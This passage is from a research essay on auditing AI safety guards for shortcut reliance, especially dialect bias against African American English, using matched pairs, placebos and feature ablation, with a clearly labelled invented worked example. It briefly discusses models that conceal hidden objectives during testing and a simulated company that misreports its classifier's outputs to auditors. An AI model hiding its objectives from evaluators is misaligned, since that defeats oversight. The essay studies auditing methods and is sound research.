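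AI agents could run most of these audits at a reasonable cost, but some should involve people. Blinded tests with people are feasible, because Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. If the autoencoder group found more shortcuts than the middle group without raising more false alarms, that would be direct evidence that sparse autoencoders help auditors discover shortcuts. If both internal groups did equally well and beat the output-only group, auditors would have reason to ask for access to hidden states but could use simpler tools than sparse autoencoders.

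## A worked audit of one guard for dialect

An auditor who already suspects a guard of dialect bias has nothing left to discover, but still has to show that the guard relies on the dialect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, describe three levels of evidence for this kind of claim:

1. The cue predicts the labels. A rule that looks only at the cue can guess many of the labels in a dataset.
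2. The guard's verdicts correlate with the cue. Among texts with the same label, the guard flags those with the cue more often.
3. Changing only the cue changes the verdict.

All three levels need only a guard's outputs and some labelled data. Two further levels, which need the guard's hidden states, can show where in the guard the reliance is located and whether a developer can remove it.

### Paired edits with a placebo

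Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested guards that decide whether to block an action that an AI agent is about to take. Their main dataset has 1,220 actions. For some of them, the agent's history includes text that an attacker planted inside a tag with the word "information". This tag appears in the history of all 352 unsafe actions and 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that blocked every action with the tag would catch all the unsafe actions but also block 37% of the safe ones.

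At the second level, they compared seven guards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model with a guard prompt, had the largest gap, blocking 74.5% of safe actions with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. The two groups also differ in what the user asked for and what the agent did, so the tag may not be the cause of the gap.

For the third level, they chose 64 actions with the tag, half of them safe, and edited each one. One edit reworded the tag to call the text "untrusted external content". Another replaced the name of the agent's tool with a meaningless code. A placebo edit changed only the spacing of the data. Haiku can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they asked about each version three times and mixed the versions together, in case the service changed during the test. They then computed

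effect = average of [Pr(block | edited version) − Pr(block | original)]

| Edit | Claude Haiku 4.5 (points) | Haiku, minus placebo | GPT-5.6 Luna (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded tag | −8.3 | −6.8 | 0.0 |
| Meaningless tool name | +11.5 | +13.0 | +1.0 |
| Placebo | −1.6 | | +1.0 |

Haiku blocked every unsafe action in every version, so all the changes concern safe actions. For those alone, the effects are twice as large.

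The effects almost disappeared on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, although Luna had blocked tagged safe actions 10.5 points more often than untagged ones. An auditor who had stopped at the second level would have wrongly concluded that the tag's wording was affecting Luna's verdicts. Rewording the tag changed 3 of 64 verdicts from TS-Guard, a model built for this task.

Even the Haiku result doesn't prove a shortcut. The new tag is a more explicit warning about the text than the old one, and a guard could reasonably be more careful about a tool with a meaningless name. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge both points, but had no independent check that the edits preserved everything relevant to safety. That check matters even more for dialect, because an edit changes most of the message.

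### Dialect pairs on real filters

The closest published audit tests filters for image generators. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to translate 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image descriptions into five dialects of English. NSFW-T, an open filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless descriptions in mainstream American English and 32.4% in African American English.

The placebo added random typos to each mainstream description, enough to move its numerical representation as far as the translation had. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by only 0.03 points, so unfamiliar spelling alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The filter flagged Indian English about as often as mainstream American English, and Jamaican English only half as often.

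OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite mistake. It caught 30.0% of the harmful descriptions in mainstream American English and 26.9% of those in African American English. Its false positives hardly changed between the two dialects, so an audit that used only harmless pairs would have missed the difference.

### Two internal levels

At the fourth level, the auditor tests whether an internal feature responds to the cue, and at the fifth, whether ablating that feature closes the gap in verdicts. Both tests are necessary because a guard can encode a dialect without using it to reach a verdict.

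No published study appears to have run all five levels on a guard for dialect or identity. Kim and colleagues audited for dialect up to the third level and then tried retraining. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* intervened on a dialect direction, but in general-purpose language models rather than guards. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) ablated attention heads in toxicity classifiers, but its aim was to make them more robust to altered text.

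### An invented guard at all five levels

All numbers in this example are invented. The guard has open weights and always gives the same score to the same text, so the auditor needs to run each text only once.

**Level 1.** A labelled dataset similar to the guard's training data has 1,000 texts in African American English, of which 400 (40%) are labelled unsafe, and 9,000 in mainstream American English, of which 1,800 (20%) are labelled unsafe. Dialect therefore predicts the label.

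**Level 2.** The guard flags 90 of the 600 harmless texts in African American English (15%) and 360 of the 7,200 harmless mainstream ones (5%). Differences in topic could explain some or all of the gap.

**Level 3.** The auditor collects 400 harmless matched pairs and runs the guard on both versions of each.

| | Mainstream version flagged | Mainstream version passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English version flagged | 18 | 30 | 48 |
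| African American English version passed | 6 | 346 | 352 |
| Total | 24 | 376 | 400 |

In 364 pairs, both versions get the same verdict. If dialect had no effect, each of the other 36 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues also used for their dialect pairs, measures how far the split is from even:

(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16

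A value this large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100,000. The exact coin-toss calculation, which is safer when few pairs differ, gives about 7 in 100,000. Treating the 48 and the 24 as counts from two unrelated samples ignores the pairing and would give about 3 in 1,000.

The test shows that there is a difference but not how large it is. The false positive rates are 12% and 6%, and the standard error of the gap is

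√(30 + 6 − (30 − 6)² / 400) / 400 = 0.0147

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 3.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

As a placebo, the auditor rewrites each mainstream version in other mainstream words, changing about as many words as the translation did. The guard flags 26 of these paraphrases, compared with 24 of the mainstream versions. Subtracting this half-point effect leaves 5.5 points attributable to the dialect.

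**Level 4.** The auditor uses a separate set of pairs to pick the sparse-autoencoder feature that best distinguishes the two dialects. In the 400 test pairs, this feature is active on 340 of the African American English versions and 20 of the mainstream ones. It is active on only 30 of 400 informal texts in mainstream American English, so it isn't just a feature for informal writing.

At **level 5**, the auditor ablates the feature and reruns the guard on the 400 harmless pairs and on 400 harmful pairs made the same way.

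| Guard | Harmless, African American English: flagged | Harmless, mainstream: flagged | Harmful, African American English: caught | Harmful, mainstream: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 24 | 340 | 332 |
| Dialect feature ablated | 30 | 24 | 320 | 332 |
| Random feature ablated | 47 | 24 | 339 | 331 |

Ablating the dialect feature shrinks the gap from 24 texts to 6, or from 6 points to 1.5. The random feature is a control, so it has to be active on these texts about as often and as strongly as the dialect feature. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, which would make any other feature look important by comparison. A single random feature is still a weak comparison. If the auditor tried 99 and none closed as much of the gap, the chance of a result this extreme would be about 1 in 100 if the dialect feature were no different from the random ones.

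The remaining gap of 1.5 points could be due to chance. If all 18 texts the guard no longer flags come from the 30 pairs in which it had flagged only the African American English version, the split is now 12 to 6. Fair coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about 24% of the time. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 3.6 points, so the auditor can't report that the ablation closed it completely.

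### A repair that raises misses

The ablated guard catches 20 fewer of the 400 harmful texts in African American English, so its recall in that dialect falls from 85% to 80%. At these rates, in a stream of 100,000 messages in the dialect, 1,000 of them harmful, it would produce about 4,450 fewer false positives and 50 more misses. Many operators would accept that trade if the missed messages were mild insults, but not if they were credible threats. Some of the missed messages would probably be aimed at other speakers of the dialect, so the repair could also expose the people it helps to more harmful messages.

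The auditor should also try raising the original guard's threshold until it flags only 30 of the harmless texts in African American English. If this loses no more recall than the ablation does, the ablation has little practical advantage, although it would still be evidence of where the bias comes from.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) was an early attempt to remove dialect from a classifier's hidden states by training it against an adversary that tried to predict dialect. With the Founta dataset, the share of harmless African American English tweets wrongly labelled "offensive" fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. With the Davidson dataset, it rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, a difference of about two tweets. Annotators had labelled 97% of the African American English tweets in that test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. More importantly, accuracy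 dropped sharply when training against the adversary went on too long.

Side effects can also differ between models, so a developer can't assume that a repair that was harmless in one guard will be harmless in another. The steering method in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* raised perplexity on mainstream text by less than 5% in five of six models, but by 19% in Phi-3.

Retraining is the main alternative to ablation. Kim and colleagues retrained NSFW-T's underlying model on their own image descriptions. After training on mainstream English alone, its false positive rates in the five dialects differed from the mainstream rate by 11.5 points on average. The difference fell to 0.1 points when 1% of the training texts were in the dialects. This is encouraging, but real messages would probably require more dialect examples, because the same translator wrote the training and test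 texts and the task was easy enough for the retrained filter to get nearly every text right.

### Translations that change the meaning

The third level depends on both versions of a pair meaning the same thing. One of Kim and colleagues' examples describes a boy whose face is "bruised and exhausted", but in the African American English version he is "tired as hell". The translation adds a mild swear word, and a filter might react to that instead of the dialect.

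They checked their translations by having a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into mainstream English. An automatic judge found that 98.5% of the results had the same content as the originals. This check can miss swearing added in the first translation, because the second model may turn "tired as hell" back into "exhausted". They list the lack of a check by native speakers as a limitation.

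Native speakers can judge the two versions directly. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers judged whether translated tweets kept their meaning and sentiment, and whether the dialect sounded natural. All three gave the same answer about meaning for 91.3% of the tweets. That figure measures agreement between the judges, so an auditor should also report how many pairs they accepted.

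The judges shouldn't know which texts the guard flagged, or they might look harder for faults in those pairs. Suppose they reject 40 of the 400 invented pairs. These include 12 of the 30 pairs in which the guard flagged only the African American English version and 1 of the 6 in which it flagged only the mainstream version. The split becomes 18 to 5, and a split that uneven would still occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the gap falls from 6 points to 3.6, so poor translations would account for a large part of the original estimate.

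### Slang that carries both dialect and insult

Some words typical of the dialect can also be insults. Reclaimed slurs are the clearest case, and even members of the same community may disagree about them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that automated moderation does not capture these differences in attitude.

A feature for such a word could pass both internal tests, because it would be active mostly on African American English and ablating it would close part of the gap. But ablating it would also remove evidence the guard needs to recognise real insults. The harmful pairs would show this loss only if they included hostile uses of the same word.

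The auditor can check for this problem by separating the pairs whose African American English version contains a reclaimed slur or a swear word. Suppose that 100 of the 400 pairs do, and that they account for 24 of the 30 pairs flagged only in that dialect and 2 of the 6 flagged only in mainstream English. Of the other 300 pairs, 6 are flagged only in African American English and 4 only in mainstream English, which is no evidence of an effect. The guard would then be reacting to particular words that are common in the dialect, much as Harris and colleagues found for older classifiers. Speakers would still suffer the false positives, but the developer would need to teach the guard to tell friendly uses of those words from hostile ones rather than ablate a "dialect" feature.

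### Several features for one cue

Ablating one feature can also make a guard look less biased than it is. A harmless text might have a logit gap of −1 in mainstream American English. In an African American English version, one feature responds to the text's vocabulary and another to its double negatives, and each adds 1.2 to the gap, raising it to 1.4. If the guard flags texts with a gap above zero, ablating either feature alone lowers the gap to 0.2 and the text is still flagged, so counting changed verdicts would miss the effect of both features.

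| Features ablated | Logit gap | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.80 | Flagged |
| Either one | 0.2 | 0.55 | Flagged |
| Both | −1.0 | 0.27 | Passed |

An auditor who ablated the features one at a time and counted changed verdicts would find no effect from either, although together they are the only cause of the false positive. Each ablation does lower the score by 0.25, which hints at their effect.

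Research on Arabic suggests that this could be common for dialects. Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, looked for neurons that respond to particular dialects in two Arabic language models. These made up less than 1% of the models' neurons and captured only 5% to 21% of the direction that separates a dialect from Modern Standard Arabic. Amplifying them sometimes strengthened a dialect that the prompt already used, but it couldn't make the models switch to a dialect when the prompt was in standard Arabic, whereas adding the whole direction could. The study tested how models write in a dialect rather than how they judge text written in one, and single neurons may be narrower than sparse-autoencoder features.

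An auditor can check for this by also ablating the whole dialect direction, computed from separate matched pairs. If that closes much more of the gap than ablating the feature does, the feature captures only part of the cue. Ablating the direction is likely to remove more unrelated information, so the auditor has to measure recall again.

### Who can run which level

| Level | What the auditor needs | Guard with open weights | Guard behind an interface |
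|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cue predicts labels | Labelled training data | Only if the developer publishes the data | Only if the developer publishes the data |
| 2. Verdicts correlate with cue | Verdicts on natural texts | Anyone | Any customer |
| 3. Changing the cue changes the verdict | Verdicts on matched pairs | Anyone | Any customer |
| 4. A feature responds to the cue | Hidden states | Anyone | The company, or someone it admits |
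| 5. Ablation closes the gap | The ability to change hidden states | Anyone | The company, or someone it admits |

Open weights don't solve the problem at the first level, because a developer can release a guard and keep its training data private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies access to training data as "outside-the-box", separate from access to the model. An outsider can substitute a public dataset, but the result may not hold for the guard's training data.

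The third level is cheap. Demirkiran and Ernstberger paid $3.41 for 960 calls to Haiku. At that rate, running 400 pairs and their placebo versions three times each would take 3,600 calls and cost about $13. Good translations and native speakers' time would cost far more.

### Should auditors have a right to internal access?

Internal access adds little when measuring a gap. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups, then trained neural networks to estimate those gaps. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating network was large enough, while access to hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Their classifiers had just five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to guards, but the reason for the result should still apply, since a gap in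 verdicts is a property of the outputs. In the invented audit, using 1,600 pairs instead of 400 would halve the width of the interval, which access to hidden states could not do.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that AI regulation should use more internal evidence, but they rate it "not needed" for setting bounds on bias. They think regulators need it for claims such as the absence of hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same outputs as one that has none. Companies also have reasons to refuse internal access, and Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and the privacy of personal information.

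The case for access to a classifier's internals is stronger when the auditor can't trust the company's answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a company that reports its classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Auditors who saw only the verdicts did no better than chance at spotting the false reports. Those who had the raw score and all the hidden layers ranked a false report as more suspicious than an honest one about 69% of the time on average, which is still far from reliable. If the guard is already in use, auditors can also send their pairs through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company doesn't know which messages belong to the audit.

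Another argument for internal access is that outputs can reveal only the faults someone tests for. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that querying a model can't efficiently cover all its possible inputs. This is a good reason to want internal access when searching for unknown shortcuts, but a weak one once the auditor has a specific dialect to test. The argument also assumes that internal tools would find what queries miss, which blinded tests have not yet shown for guards.

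Internal access is most useful for choosing a repair, which is mainly the developer's job. A regulator could therefore require every company to let auditors run many matched pairs and see the scores as well as the verdicts. If the pairs revealed a gap, the company would have to explain and repair it, using internal tests if it wished. The auditor would then test the repaired guard on harmless and harmful pairs the company had never seen. This would protect users without exposing the company's weights, but the auditor would have to take the company's explanation of the cause on trust. Where the explanation matters, for example because the company says the guard is reacting to insults and not to dialect, the regulator could let an auditor run the ablations on the company's premises.
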